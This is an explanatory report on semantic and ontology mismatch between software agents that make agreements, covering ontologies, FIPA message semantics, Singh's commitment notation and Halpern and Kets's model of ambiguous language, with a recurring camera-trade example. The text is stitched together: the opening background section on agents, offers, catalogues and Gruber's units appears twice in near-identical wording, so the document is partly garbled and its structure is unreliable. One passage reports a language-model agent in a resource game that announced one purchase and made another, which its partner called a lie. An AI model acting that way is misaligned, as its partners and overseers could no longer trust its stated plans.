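# Semantic and ontology mismatch between agents that make agreements

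## Background on agents, ontologies and commitments

Semantic and ontology mismatch can occur when two computer programs make an agreement on behalf of their owners. The programs use the same words for a good, a contract term or a promise but attach different meanings to them, so they record different deals. Computer scientists have worked on the underlying problem since the early 1990s, when they began to design standard languages that would let programs from different makers exchange knowledge and requests.

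A software agent is a program that observes its environment, makes decisions and acts in pursuit of set objectives. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) applies this definition both to the rule-based systems of the 1990s and to today's agents, which run on large language models. An agent that buys for a company might be told to buy twenty cameras, then search several suppliers' catalogues, ask for prices, compare the quotes and accept one. A supplier's agent quotes prices within limits its owner has set and passes accepted orders to the warehouse. Different firms often build these agents, and neither firm can look inside the other's program.

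An offer is a message that commits its sender to supply the goods if the receiver accepts the terms. Whether a message is an offer depends on the conventions of the trade. Singh points out in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that a broker's stock quote only reports the last known price, while a merchant's quote to a customer can count as an offer to sell at that price. The offer may stay open for 30 days between businesses, or for a minute when an airline quotes a fare. A contract term is one provision of the resulting agreement, such as the price, the delivery date or the description of the goods.

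### Two catalogues and two ontologies

An agent needs some scheme of the kinds of things it deals with, their properties and the relations between them. Computer scientists call such a scheme an ontology, a word borrowed from philosophy. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) defines it as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", where the conceptualization is the simplified picture of the world that a program works with. Gruber adds that every agent is committed to some such picture, explicitly or implicitly. This report uses the word for both explicit and implicit schemes, because a catalogue's headings or a language model's learned associations can contain a scheme that nobody wrote out as logic.

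Product catalogues are a simple example of ontology mismatch. Shvaiko and Euzenat (2004), in *A Survey of Schema-based Matching Approaches*, describe a company that acquires another and has to merge their product databases. Both databases have the heading "Office Products", which seems easy to match, but one firm's "Digital Cameras" is narrower than the other's "Photo and Cameras", so the merged catalogue has to place the first heading under the second.

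Suppose that two such firms trade instead of merging. The seller files webcams under "Digital Cameras", and the buyer files them with computer accessories. The buyer's agent orders twenty digital cameras at the lowest available price, the seller's agent picks the cheapest twenty items under that heading, and the parcel contains webcams. Every message arrived, and each agent acted correctly according to its own firm's catalogue.

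Writing the scheme down as formal definitions helps, but the definitions can contain mistakes that are hard to spot. Gruber works through an ontology for engineers in which a physical quantity is a magnitude paired with a unit. His first version allowed only seven units (metre, second, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole and candela), so a weight in pounds would not have been a quantity. Gruber himself objects that the list reflected one way of encoding quantities and did not belong in the definition of a quantity. His second version makes "unit of measure" a separate class that other people can add to.

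### The parts of a message

An agent communication language is a standard for messages between software agents. Its main design idea comes from speech act theory, a theory in the philosophy of language that treats an utterance as an action and separates what a speaker says from what the speaker does by saying it. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates this with an example from football.

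## Background on agents, ontologies and commitments

Semantic and ontology mismatch can occur when two computer programs make an agreement on behalf of their owners. The programs use the same words for a good, a contract term or a promise but interpret them differently, so each records a different deal. Computer scientists have worked on the underlying problem since the early 1990s, when they began to design standard languages that would let programs from different makers exchange knowledge and requests.

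A software agent is a program that observes its environment, makes decisions and acts to pursue set objectives. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) applies this definition both to the rule-based systems of the 1990s and to today's agents, which run on large language models. A company's buying agent might be asked to buy twenty cameras, search several suppliers' catalogues, request prices, compare the quotes and accept one. The supplier's agent quotes prices within limits that its owner has set and passes accepted orders to the warehouse. Different firms often build the two agents, and neither firm can inspect the other's program.

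An offer is a message that commits its sender to supply the goods if the receiver accepts the terms. Whether a message is an offer depends on the conventions of the trade. Singh points out in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that a broker's stock quote only reports the last known price, while a merchant's quote to a customer can count as an offer to sell at that price. Such an offer may stay open for 30 days between businesses, or for a minute when an airline quotes a fare. A contract term is one provision of the agreement that results from an accepted offer, such as the price, the delivery date or the description of the goods.

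### Two catalogues and two ontologies

To make agreements, an agent needs some scheme of the kinds of things it deals in, their properties and the relations between them. Computer scientists borrowed the word ontology from philosophy for such a scheme. Gruber (1993), in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, defines it as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", where the conceptualization is the simplified picture of the world that a program works with. He adds that every agent has one, explicit or implicit. Here, ontology includes implicit schemes as well as explicit ones, because a catalogue's headings or a language model's learned associations can contain a scheme that nobody wrote out as logic.

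*A Survey of Schema-based Matching Approaches* (Shvaiko and Euzenat, 2004) gives the example of a company that acquires another and has to merge their product databases. Both firms have an "Office Products" heading, and these two could be merged. But one firm's "Digital Cameras" heading is narrower than the other's "Photo and Cameras", so the merged catalogue has to place the first under the second.

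Now suppose two such firms trade instead of merging. The seller lists webcams under "Digital Cameras", while the buyer lists them under computer accessories. The buyer's agent orders twenty digital cameras at the lowest available price, the seller's agent picks the cheapest twenty items under that heading, and the parcel contains webcams. Every message arrived, and each agent acted correctly according to its own firm's catalogue.

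Formal definitions help, but they can contain errors that are hard to spot. Gruber works through an ontology for engineers in which a physical quantity is a pair consisting of a magnitude and a unit. His first version allowed only seven units (metre, second, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole and candela), so a weight in pounds would not have been a quantity. Gruber himself criticises this version, arguing that the list of units reflected one way of encoding quantities and did not belong in the definition of a quantity. His second version makes "unit of measure" a separate class that other people can add to.

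### The parts of a message

An agent communication language is a standard for messages between software agents. Its main design idea comes from speech act theory, a theory in the philosophy of language that treats an utterance as an action and separates its content from the type of act the speaker performs. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates the difference with football. When the referee says "foul", it is a foul and the state of the game changes. A fan who posts the same word online can inform or misinform readers but cannot make it an official foul.

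Agent communication languages have a separate field for the type of act, called the performative. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) explain "ask-if" as "is it true that…", "tell" as "it is true that…", and "perform" as "please perform the following action". The same statement about a camera's price can follow "ask-if" or "tell", and the receiver knows from the performative alone whether the sender wants an answer or is giving one.

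The fullest standard of this kind came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, a body that set standards for agent software. FIPA (2002) lists thirteen possible parts of a message. Only the performative is mandatory, although FIPA expected most messages to have a sender, a receiver and some content as well. A seller's proposal in the camera trade might look like this, with the content paraphrased in English:

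| Part | What it holds | In the camera trade |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | the type of act | propose |
| Sender and receiver | the names of the two agents | the seller's agent, the buyer's agent |
| Content | what the act is about | 20 digital cameras at 90 euros each, delivery by Friday |
| Language | the formal language of the content | SL |
| Ontology | the scheme that gives the content's symbols a meaning | "camera-trade" |

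The content language, such as SL or KIF (a notation for predicate logic), supplies the grammar. Either language can express "for every x, if x is a camera, then x has a price", but the ontology has to define what a camera is. The remaining seven parts mostly organize the conversation, for instance by linking a reply to the message it answers. One of them sets a deadline for the reply, and FIPA specifies that the sender states it according to the clock of its own platform.

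### Why a shared name is not enough

The ontology part of a message holds a name. If the receiver does not recognise the name, it can reply with a "not-understood" message, which at least reveals the problem. If both agents recognise the name but apply it differently, nothing in the exchange triggers that reply. FIPA leaves the interpretation of content to the receiver and warns that sender and receiver might interpret a referring expression differently. It also allows the sender to omit the ontology where the community of agents commonly understands it. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) says the ontology part was "merely a label", with no mechanism behind it for agents that did not already have an identical model.

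Under Gruber's definition, an agent commits to an ontology only if its observable actions are consistent with the ontology's definitions. A label is therefore not enough to establish commitment, and a program can act consistently with the definitions for a long time before a case arises in which it does not.

Guarino (1998) defines a conceptualization mathematically in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*. Let D be the set of things under discussion and W the set of possible states of the world. A concept such as "in stock" is a function from W to subsets of D. For any state of the warehouse, it returns the items in stock in that state. A relation between n things is a function from W to sets of ordered n-tuples. Guarino's conceptualization is the triple ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩, where ℜ is the set of these functions. A concept is therefore a rule for all possible cases, and the list of items that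 satisfy it today is only one of its values. This means two programs can produce identical lists from every catalogue they have processed so far and different lists from the next one.

An ontology in Guarino's sense is a set of logical axioms meant to capture the intended interpretations of a vocabulary, though it usually admits some unintended ones too. For a system A, the intended interpretations form a set I(A), which lies inside the set O(A) of interpretations that its axioms admit. The same holds for a system B. Agreement requires that I(A) and I(B) overlap. But O(A) and O(B) can overlap even when I(A) and I(B) do not, and then comparing the two ontologies falsely suggests that the systems share intended interpretations.

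Guarino (2021), in *Computational Ontologies and their Logical Models*, illustrates false agreement with the word "service". Agent A means a commitment and agent B means an action, but both have loose ontologies that admit either interpretation. Guarino calls the overlap between the interpretations they admit an "area of false agreement". Adding a few axioms to each ontology shrinks the two sets of interpretations until they no longer overlap, exposing the difference. Guarino uses toy blocks to show that more axioms cannot draw a distinction if the vocabulary lacks the words for it. A catalogue with no property for an item's condition cannot distinguish a new camera from a refurbished one, however many rules its designer adds.

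Researchers differ on how much detail an ontology should include. Gruber recommended that it make as few claims about the world as its purpose allows, so that each party stays free to specialise it. Guarino objects to deliberately vague vocabularies, such as the organization ontology of the web standards body W3C. He says that vagueness lets more people reuse a vocabulary but cannot help them agree on meaning where they did not already agree. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Gruber also wanted any distinction worth making to be defined as tightly as possible. For trading agents, the hard part is knowing in advance which distinctions will matter. For example, the question of whether a webcam counts as a camera may not come up until someone orders the cheapest camera in a shop.

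### From KQML to the language-model protocols

The first widely known agent communication language was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. It came out of an early 1990s research programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, on building knowledge bases that different programs could share. KQML's designers therefore pictured agents as knowledge bases that query one another and tell one another facts. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes KQML's extensible set of performatives as the groundwork for later patterns such as negotiation.

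FIPA began in 1996 as a Swiss non-profit association and produced KQML's successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language. By June 2002 it had 56 members, including companies and universities, and that December it made its message specification a standard. Several agent platforms adopted the language, but FIPA never got the commercial support it had hoped for. The association dissolved in 2005, when an IEEE committee took over its work.

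Researchers have offered several explanations for the weak uptake. When KQML and FIPA's language were the only two fully specified agent communication languages, Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that disputes over formal semantics had drawn attention away from practical questions. Yuan and colleagues put more weight on the ontologies, which had to be written and maintained by hand. They found the resulting systems too rigid for open environments and hard to connect to ordinary web software. These explanations are compatible, but neither group measured how much each cause contributed.

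An agent built on a language model can read English, so it does not need a formal content language. According to *G2CP* (2026), such agents typically drop structured protocols in favour of natural language. New standards followed. The AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and Google published Agent2Agent in 2025 for messages between agents on different platforms. On 10 December 2025 the standards body Ecma International (2025) published five standards and a technical report for the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP). NLIP defines a common envelope for text, structured data and other content, and each agent translates between that envelope and its own internal structures.

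The new message formats still resemble the old ones. Fleming and colleagues give an example message with a performative, a sender, a receiver and content, but the content is an English sentence asking for a flight to New York, and no part of the message names an ontology. Yuan and colleagues compared 18 recent protocols and found that most do little to check whether both sides mean the same thing. Nobody has to write an ontology before the agents can talk, so the work that burdened FIPA's users has largely gone. Each agent still has an ontology, but it is now inside the model or the company's database, where the other side cannot read it.

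### Writing down a promise

A message passes, but the promise it makes can last for weeks, and researchers on multiagent systems needed a way to record it. They use the term commitment for a promise that one party, the debtor, owes to another, the creditor. The notation is

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

and it means that if the condition comes true, the debtor owes the creditor the result. The words debtor and creditor only mark the direction; no money need change hands. Nor does the creditor have to be the one who benefits. In one of Singh's examples a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer: the merchant is the creditor, and the customer appears only inside the result.

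The seller's proposal in the camera trade creates this commitment:

C(seller, buyer, buyer pays 1,800 euros, buyer receives 20 digital cameras)

Until either event happens, the commitment is in force but nothing is due. When the buyer pays, the condition is met and the seller owes the cameras unconditionally. Singh calls the commitment detached at this point. When the cameras arrive, the result is true and the commitment is discharged. A detached commitment that fails to be discharged is violated. Singh imposes no order on the two events, so a seller who delivers before payment has discharged the commitment early. Each commitment binds only its debtor, so the buyer's duty to pay for those cameras would need a second commitment, from the buyer to the seller.

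The debtor can also cancel a commitment or delegate it to someone else, and the creditor can release the debtor or assign the claim to a new creditor. All of these acts are public. This is the main difference from the formal meaning of FIPA messages, which depends on the sender's beliefs and intentions. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every passenger, yet it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. Anyone with a record of the tickets and the boarding can tell which commitments the airline violated, without knowing what it intended.

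Commitments leave many details unspecified, and Singh thinks they should. A merchant who commits to supply a particular make of cello string does not say whether it will be the oldest or the newest in stock. A contract that specified this would be hard to check and would restrict the merchant needlessly. But both parties must understand the words in the condition and the result in the same way. Singh treats this as a requirement for successful business, and the notation does not ensure it. When the parcel of webcams arrives, the seller's agent marks the commitment as discharged and the buyer's agent marks it as violated, even though both have applied the definitions correctly to the same formula.

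## What counts as a mismatch and the false beliefs it produces

The two agents marked the parcel of webcams differently because they had different ideas of which deliveries would keep the promise. A deal's outcome includes what arrives, how many pieces, on what day and in what condition. An agent's reading of a term is the set of all possible outcomes that the agent counts as satisfying it. R(seller) and R(buyer) are the two agents' readings of the same term. A mismatch is any difference between these two sets, and the agents can disagree only about outcomes that are in one set but not the other.

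Two readings can be equal, as when both agents take "90 euros each" to mean 90 euros per camera with tax included. The agents then agree on whether any given payment is enough.

One agent's reading of a term can be narrower than the other's. Suppose the buyer counts only new cameras as "digital cameras" and the seller counts refurbished ones too. Every camera that fits the buyer's reading also fits the seller's, but refurbished cameras fit only the seller's.

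Readings can also partly overlap, with each including something the other excludes. In *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*, Halpern and Kets (2014) give the example of two people, one of whom calls a colour "burgundy" between 399 and 404 nanometres and the other between 401 and 406. (The numbers are made up; real red light has wavelengths above 600 nanometres.) Both would accept a car at 403 as burgundy, but only the first would accept one at 400, and only the second would accept one at 405.

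The two sets can also be disjoint. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) describes a contract for cotton to arrive on the ship Peerless from Bombay. Two ships of that name sailed, one in October and one in December. If the buyer means the October ship and the seller means the December ship, no shipment can satisfy both.

How long a mismatch goes unnoticed depends on how often outcomes fall where the two readings differ. If the readings don't overlap at all, the first delivery usually exposes the mismatch, but a small difference at the edge of a term can go unnoticed for years.

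### "Delivered by Friday"

Suppose a contract says that twenty cameras must be "delivered by Friday". The seller counts the cameras as delivered when it hands them to the carrier, and the buyer counts them as delivered when it receives them. There are three possibilities:

| What happens | Seller's verdict | Buyer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier gets the parcel by Friday and brings it by Friday | kept | kept |
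| The carrier gets the parcel by Friday and brings it later | kept | broken |
| The carrier gets the parcel after Friday | broken | broken |

There is no fourth row, because the buyer cannot receive the parcel before the carrier has it. R(buyer) therefore lies inside R(seller).

Suppose the seller always hands the parcel to the carrier on time, but the carrier delivers it late with probability 0.3. The promise is kept on both readings in 70% of deals. In the other 30%, the seller's agent records a kept promise and the buyer's agent records a broken one, even though both agents are honest and have applied their own readings correctly.

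The general formula for the probability of a dispute has two parts:

P(dispute) = P(in R(seller) but not in R(buyer)) + P(in R(buyer) but not in R(seller))

In the first part, the buyer alleges a breach that the seller denies. In the second, the seller believes it has broken the promise while the buyer is satisfied. Here the first part is 0.3. The second is 0 because every outcome that satisfies the buyer's reading also satisfies the seller's, so only the buyer ever alleges a breach.

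The agent with the stricter reading is the one that believes a parcel is late. If the seller meant receipt and the buyer meant handover, the agents would still disagree in 30% of deals, but the seller would believe those parcels were late and the buyer would believe they were on time. When the two readings only partly overlap, either kind of disagreement can occur.

The number of disputes is also a poor measure of how well a seller performs. If the seller hands over only 90% of parcels on time and the carrier is still late with 30% of those, disputes fall to 27% of deals, but in another 10% both agents agree that the seller broke the promise.

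### What each agent believes

A mismatch can produce different false beliefs depending on when it takes effect:

| Case | Seller's agent believes | Buyer's agent believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | The parties agreed on handover by Friday | The parties agreed on receipt by Friday | They agreed on the words, and the difference matters to the buyer |
| Missed agreement | The buyer needs receipt by Friday, which the seller cannot promise | The seller cannot even ship by Friday | The buyer only needed handover by Friday, which the seller could have promised |
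| Disputed breach | The seller kept the promise | The seller broke the promise | The outcome satisfies one reading and not the other |
| Mismatch that never comes to light | The seller kept the promise, and both parties meant the same by it | The same | The outcome satisfies both readings, which still differ |

These cases can follow one another. The Friday contract is a false agreement as soon as both sides accept it. It becomes a disputed breach if the carrier is late, and otherwise the mismatch stays hidden. A mismatch on a point that matters to neither side, such as the colour of the box, is not a false agreement. Some mismatches benefit both sides, as can happen with learned signals.

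Missed agreements are hard to study because they leave no contract or delivery behind. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a close example. In its free-text condition, agents built on language models negotiated in ordinary English, and a program searched their messages for the word ACCEPT. In a new run of 30 negotiations with a small Llama model, the program counted 27 agreements. The researchers read the other three negotiations and found that two had also ended in agreement. In one, an agent had written out "the agreed-upon allocation" without the word ACCEPT. In the other, ACCEPT was on the same line as the numbers, but the program recognized it only on a line of its own. The agents had understood each other, so these were not quite missed agreements between them, but a marketplace run by the same program would not have carried out either deal.

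How long a mismatch stays hidden depends on how often the agents meet a case where their meanings give different results. If a carrier is late 30% of the time, independently from deal to deal, the chance of no dispute in ten deals is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If it is late only 1% of the time, the chance of no dispute in fifty deals is about 61%. When such cases are rare, a long record without disputes is therefore weak evidence that two agents mean the same thing.

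People rarely look for the difference because they assume there is none. Solan and colleagues gave laypeople and judges disputed insurance cases and found that both groups overestimated how many others shared their interpretation. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated the experiment with 1,380 participants and 25 insurance terms. One policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and participants had to decide whether it covered a roof damaged by waves that such a wind drove off a lake. In cases designed to be controversial, participants overestimated agreement with their own answer by about 15 percentage points on average.

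The last column of the table assumes an observer who knows both readings, but the agents have no such observer. Beun, van Eijk and Prüst illustrate this in *Ontological Feedback in Multiagent Systems* with two small ontologies. One classifies anything large and seagoing as a vessel, the other as a whale. A person sees a mismatch only because they already know that ships are not alive. Beun and colleagues argue that for two agents that only steer around large things in the sea, the only difference is the word. The agents' own definitions would conflict if both used the word "vessel", but one required vessels to be inanimate, the other required them to be animate, and both held that nothing can be both.

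Comparing readings in this way requires a description of outcomes that both agents accept. In the Friday example, both agents can accept "handed over on Thursday, received on Monday" as a report of what happened. Without such a description, two agents cannot easily establish that they disagree.

### Lying, conflicting preferences, vagueness, gaps and observations

Agents disagree for many reasons besides mismatch. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) classifies differences in interpretation and ethical values as subjective, and differences in knowledge and goals as objective. That grouping is too coarse for contracts, because two agents with identical values can still interpret "delivered" differently.

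**Lying.** The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, whose work Solan and colleagues describe, held that in a typical lie the statement is false, the speaker knows it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. The honest seller in the Friday example meets none of these conditions. The borderline case is a seller that means handover, knows the buyer means receipt, and writes "delivered by Friday" anyway. Its promise is sincere on its own reading, but it intends the buyer to believe something else.

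Coleman and Kay tested a similar story on 67 people. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but does not mention that she had a date with him the night before. Of the participants, 63% said she had not lied, 27% said she had and 10% could not decide. Whether or not the knowing seller lied, the contract contains a mismatch but is not a false agreement, because only the buyer believes that the two have agreed.

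When an agent does something other than what it announced, its partner cannot easily tell whether it lied. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes a resource game in which a language-model agent wrote "They lied to me!" in its private notes because its partner had announced one purchase and made another. The judge who annotated the game found that the accusing agent had also departed from its own announced plan.

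**Conflicting preferences.** A buyer and a seller can both take "delivered" to mean receipt and still want different delivery dates. This gives them something to bargain over, but it isn't a mismatch. The case is harder to classify if the seller meant receipt when it signed but switches to handover once the parcel is late. There was no mismatch at signing, but the seller's interest has since produced one. Evidence of what the seller counted as delivery in earlier deals would help classify such a case.

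Experiments have produced mixed results on how much sympathy or self-interest affects interpretation. Solan and colleagues found no sign that answers depended on which party the answer would help. Waldon and colleagues found that readers gave the expected answer 89% of the time when an insurance claim was meant to be clearly covered, but only 72% of the time when it was meant to be clearly excluded, which suggests some reluctance to rule against the policyholder. None of these readers had their own money at stake, so the results may understate how much self-interest affects a real seller's interpretation.

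**Vagueness.** *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) calls a term vague if its meaning is unclear and ambiguous if it can have several meanings. "Delivered" is ambiguous because it can mean handed over or received, though each meaning is fairly precise. "Promptly" is vague because most people who use it could not name the last acceptable hour. *Stop Reducing Responsibility* gives the example of an alert telling self-driving cars to "slow down due to road conditions", which could be a problem of either kind. If one car's software always slows to 80 kilometres an hour and another's to 50, there is a mismatch, because the two readings are definite even though the English phrase is vague. If neither program has a fixed speed, there are no definite readings to compare.

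**Gaps in a contract.** A contract has a gap if it makes no provision for something that happens, so that neither agent has a verdict on that outcome. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language models negotiate catering contracts. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement, and none of the resulting contracts had a contingency clause, which sets out what happens if circumstances change. A contract can leave a detail unspecified without having a gap. In Singh's example, a merchant who promises a cello string keeps the promise by supplying any string of the right make.

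Suppose a contract requires a seller to deliver by Friday and does not mention floods, and a flood closes the road that day. If neither agent's reading covers the case, the contract has a gap. If the seller takes the omission to excuse a late delivery, while the buyer thinks the deadline applies whatever the weather, their readings conflict and there is a mismatch. The text is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell a gap from a mismatch by reading the contract.

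**Different observations.** Both agents may mean receipt but disagree about what happened, because the carrier's scanner records Friday and the buyer's warehouse records Monday. Agents can also disagree about which messages arrived, which affects whether an offer binds its sender. A useful test is to give both agents the full record and see whether they still disagree. Suppose a parcel arrives at 23:30 on Friday by a London seller's clock, which is 00:30 on Saturday by a Paris buyer's. Once the agents compare records, they agree on the exact moment of arrival but still disagree about whether it was Friday. The mismatch is therefore in the word "Friday", although it looks at first like a faulty clock.

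A case in *Talk is Cheap* is harder to classify. Under one agent's rules, "project c" required two units of stone and was worth 6, while under the other's it required five units of gold and one of wood and was worth 1. The agents had different information about the game, but they also had a mismatch as long as each used "project c" to mean its own version.

### Halpern and Kets's model of ambiguous language

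Most formal models of communication assume that agents interpret sentences in the same way and differ only in what they know. Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, drop that assumption. In their model, each agent i has information that distinguishes some possible states of the world but not others. Each agent also has its own interpretation function πᵢ, which assigns true or false to every basic sentence p in every state. The set of states in which p is true according to agent i is written pᵢ. For example, if p is "the goods were delivered by Friday" and the states are the possible outcomes of the deal, pᵢ is the set of outcomes that agent i counts as delivery by Friday. *Coordination through ambiguous language* (2022) later used the same approach to study how players coordinate.

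Halpern and Kets used the model to re-examine a theorem, proved by Robert Aumann in 1976, that two agents with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". Agents have a common prior if they assigned the same probabilities to everything before they received any information. They may later disagree about the probability of an event, and they may even know that they disagree. But as the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains, their disagreement cannot be common knowledge. Something is common knowledge between two agents when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

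The proof works by averaging. Suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1 gives event E probability p and agent 2 gives it probability q. Then agent 1 must give E probability p in every state that the two agents have not jointly ruled out. Agent 1's information divides those states into groups, and E has probability p in each group, so E also has probability p across all the states. The same argument for agent 2 gives q. Both calculations use the same event, states and prior, so p equals q.

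If the agents interpret a sentence differently, the last step fails. The two calculations then give the probabilities of different events, p₁ and p₂, which can differ even with a common prior. In the Friday example, both agents believe that the carrier will be late with probability 0.3. Before shipment, the seller's agent gives a probability of 1 that the goods will be "delivered by Friday", and the buyer's agent gives 0.7. They can share and explain these numbers without changing them. They still agree about the parcel, since both give a probability of 0.7 to its arriving by Friday.

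Halpern and Kets also prove a limit on such disagreement. If the agents interpret a sentence differently only in states whose total prior probability is at most ε, they cannot have a common belief that their probabilities for the sentence differ by more than ε. One set of states can be more probable than another only because of states that the other lacks. In the Friday example ε is 0.3, so the gap between 1 and 0.7 is the largest the theorem allows.

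All this assumes that each agent knows the other may interpret words differently. Halpern and Kets also have a version for agents who never consider this possibility. Suppose there is a single state, in which p is true for agent 1 and false for agent 2. If the agents are aware of the ambiguity, they commonly believe that one of them believes p and the other believes not-p. If they are unaware of it, agent 1 thinks that everyone believes p, and agent 2 thinks that everyone believes not-p. Halpern and Kets call this "a rather common situation", and both agents are in it when the late parcel arrives.

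Their later paper on the logic adds sentences of the form (p, i), meaning "p as agent i interprets it". With these one can write down the mistake behind a false agreement exactly. Each agent believes

(p, seller) ⇔ (p, buyer)

and this is false whenever a parcel handed over in time arrives late.

A mismatch in how agents interpret words can also lead to different beliefs about plain facts. In *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*, a central bank announces that the economy is "burgeoning". In a simplified version of the example, the economy has added 400,000, 403,000 or 405,000 jobs, with each figure equally likely. One trader takes the announcement to rule out the highest figure, the other takes it to rule out the lowest, and the true figure is 403,000. The traders then disagree about an unambiguous question, whether the economy added fewer than 404,000 jobs. The first is certain that it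 did, and the second gives it a probability of one half.

It can be impossible to tell from such numbers what caused them. The same paper gives two examples, each with two equally likely states, in which one agent assigns probability 1 to the true state and the other assigns one half. In one example, the agents interpret everything alike but the second has less information. In the other, both believe that both received the same signal, but they differ over the states in which it counts as received. The 2012 paper proves that any model with a common prior and ambiguous language has an equivalent model with a common language and different priors. An auditor who sees only the agents' stated beliefs can therefore always attribute the disagreement to different starting beliefs. Finding a mismatch requires asking what each agent counts as delivery.

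### Does an agent have one definite reading?

So far, we have assumed that an agent sorts every outcome into "satisfies the term" or "does not". Halpern and Kets say that their model requires this assumption. Each agent settles on one interpretation and is never unsure which of two to use. They add that allowing for such uncertainty would require nontrivial changes to the framework.

People often have no definite reading of a word. Waldon and colleagues offered "can't decide" as an answer, and some readers chose it. Solan and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist James Hampton asked about an animal that starts as a hummingbird, comes to look and act like a bee, and has hummingbird offspring. Thirty-eight percent of participants classified it by its appearance, 28% said it remained a hummingbird, and 16% let the answer depend on what had caused the change. Others gave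 inconsistent answers, so no single set of things matches how they used the word.

Software can be inconsistent too. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) simulated pairs of agents and certified only the terms on which the two rarely contradicted each other. When the agents had identical rules for using every term and differed only through random noise, they still contradicted each other on the certified terms about 2% of the time.

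One way to allow for this is to replace the set with a probability. Let r be the probability that an agent accepts a given outcome as satisfying the term. A definite reading is the special case in which r is always 0 or 1. If two agents judge the outcome independently, the chance that they give opposite verdicts is

r₁(1 − r₂) + r₂(1 − r₁)

Two agents that both have r = 0.9 have no mismatch, but they will still contradict each other 18% of the time. If one has r = 0.9 and the other has r = 0.7, they will contradict each other 34% of the time. A single contradiction is therefore weak evidence of a mismatch between such agents. To find a difference in r, one would have to put the same case to each agent many times.

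Interpretations may also change over time. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that meanings drift over a long exchange in natural language, so agents that start with the same interpretation can gradually come to understand the same words differently. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how fast or how often this happens. If it is right, agents whose interpretations matched when checked at the start of a negotiation may no longer agree on meaning when they sign.

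A definite set is a reasonable simplification for many trading agents. A warehouse program with a fixed rule for "delivered" has a definite set, and any agent that must mark a commitment as discharged or violated has to answer yes or no. However, an agent built on a language model might have given a different answer in the same case.

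## Whether an offer or promise binds its sender

Two agents can agree on what every word in a price quote means and still disagree about whether sending it binds the seller. In *Constitutive Interoperability*, Chopra and Singh (2008) describe a customer who takes a merchant's quote as a promise to send the goods if the customer pays first, while the merchant thinks it promises nothing.

Researchers have given two main accounts of what an offer or promise does. FIPA defines the message by the sender's beliefs and intentions, and Singh defines it by the public commitments it creates.

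### FIPA's definition of "inform" and "agree"

FIPA (2002) published a library of 22 types of message. An agent does not have to use them all, but if it uses one, it must follow FIPA's definition. Several types, including "agree" and "accept-proposal", are special cases of "inform". An agent i may inform an agent j of a statement α only if

Bᵢα ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼα ∨ Uifⱼα)

Bᵢα means that i believes α. Bifⱼα means that j already believes α or its opposite, and Uifⱼα means that j leans one way or the other without being sure. So the sender, i, must believe α and must not believe that the receiver, j, already has a view on it. The sender's intended effect is Bⱼα, which means that the receiver comes to believe α, but nothing forces the receiver to do so.

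FIPA defines agreeing to do something as informing the other agent of an intention to do it. In its example, one agent asks another to deliver a box somewhere, and the other agrees but gives the job low priority. The reply expresses an intention to deliver the box once a stated condition holds. "Accept-proposal" has the same form, except that the sender intends the other agent to act. Neither message's formal definition includes a term for obligation.

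Suppose the camera seller sincerely agrees to deliver twenty cameras after payment, then drops the plan an hour later because a better customer has called. The seller met FIPA's condition when it sent the message, so its change of mind is not a breach under the definition. The condition also excludes some ordinary business messages. A seller that closes a negotiation by repeating the agreed price knows the buyer already believes it, so the message is not a proper "inform".

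On Singh's account, the seller's agreement creates a commitment to deliver, and a private change of mind does not end it.

### The objection that nobody can inspect a belief

Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that most applications involve independently built agents, whose beliefs and intentions nobody can determine in a uniform way. Suppose the seller's agent tells the buyer's agent that twenty cameras are in stock, and the buyer wants to know whether the seller's agent believed it. The buyer cannot inspect the seller's program, and even someone who could might not find an answer. One seller's program might keep a stock table updated overnight, another might estimate stock from recent sales, and a third might be a language model with the catalogue in its prompt. Someone would have to decide which part of each program counts as a belief, and two programmers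 could decide differently.

The best way to settle whether a seller believed its statement is to make agents' beliefs open to inspection in advance. If every agent runs on a platform that keeps beliefs in a labelled store, an inspector can check whether the seller's store contained the statement when the seller sent it. According to Agent Communications Vault's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, an unsigned summary of a paper by Michael Wooldridge, he called a language verifiable if a procedure can decide in reasonable time whether a program respects the conditions on its messages. FIPA's language is not verifiable, because no procedure can decide this in every case. Wooldridge also built two simpler languages that can be checked, though the check is computationally hard.

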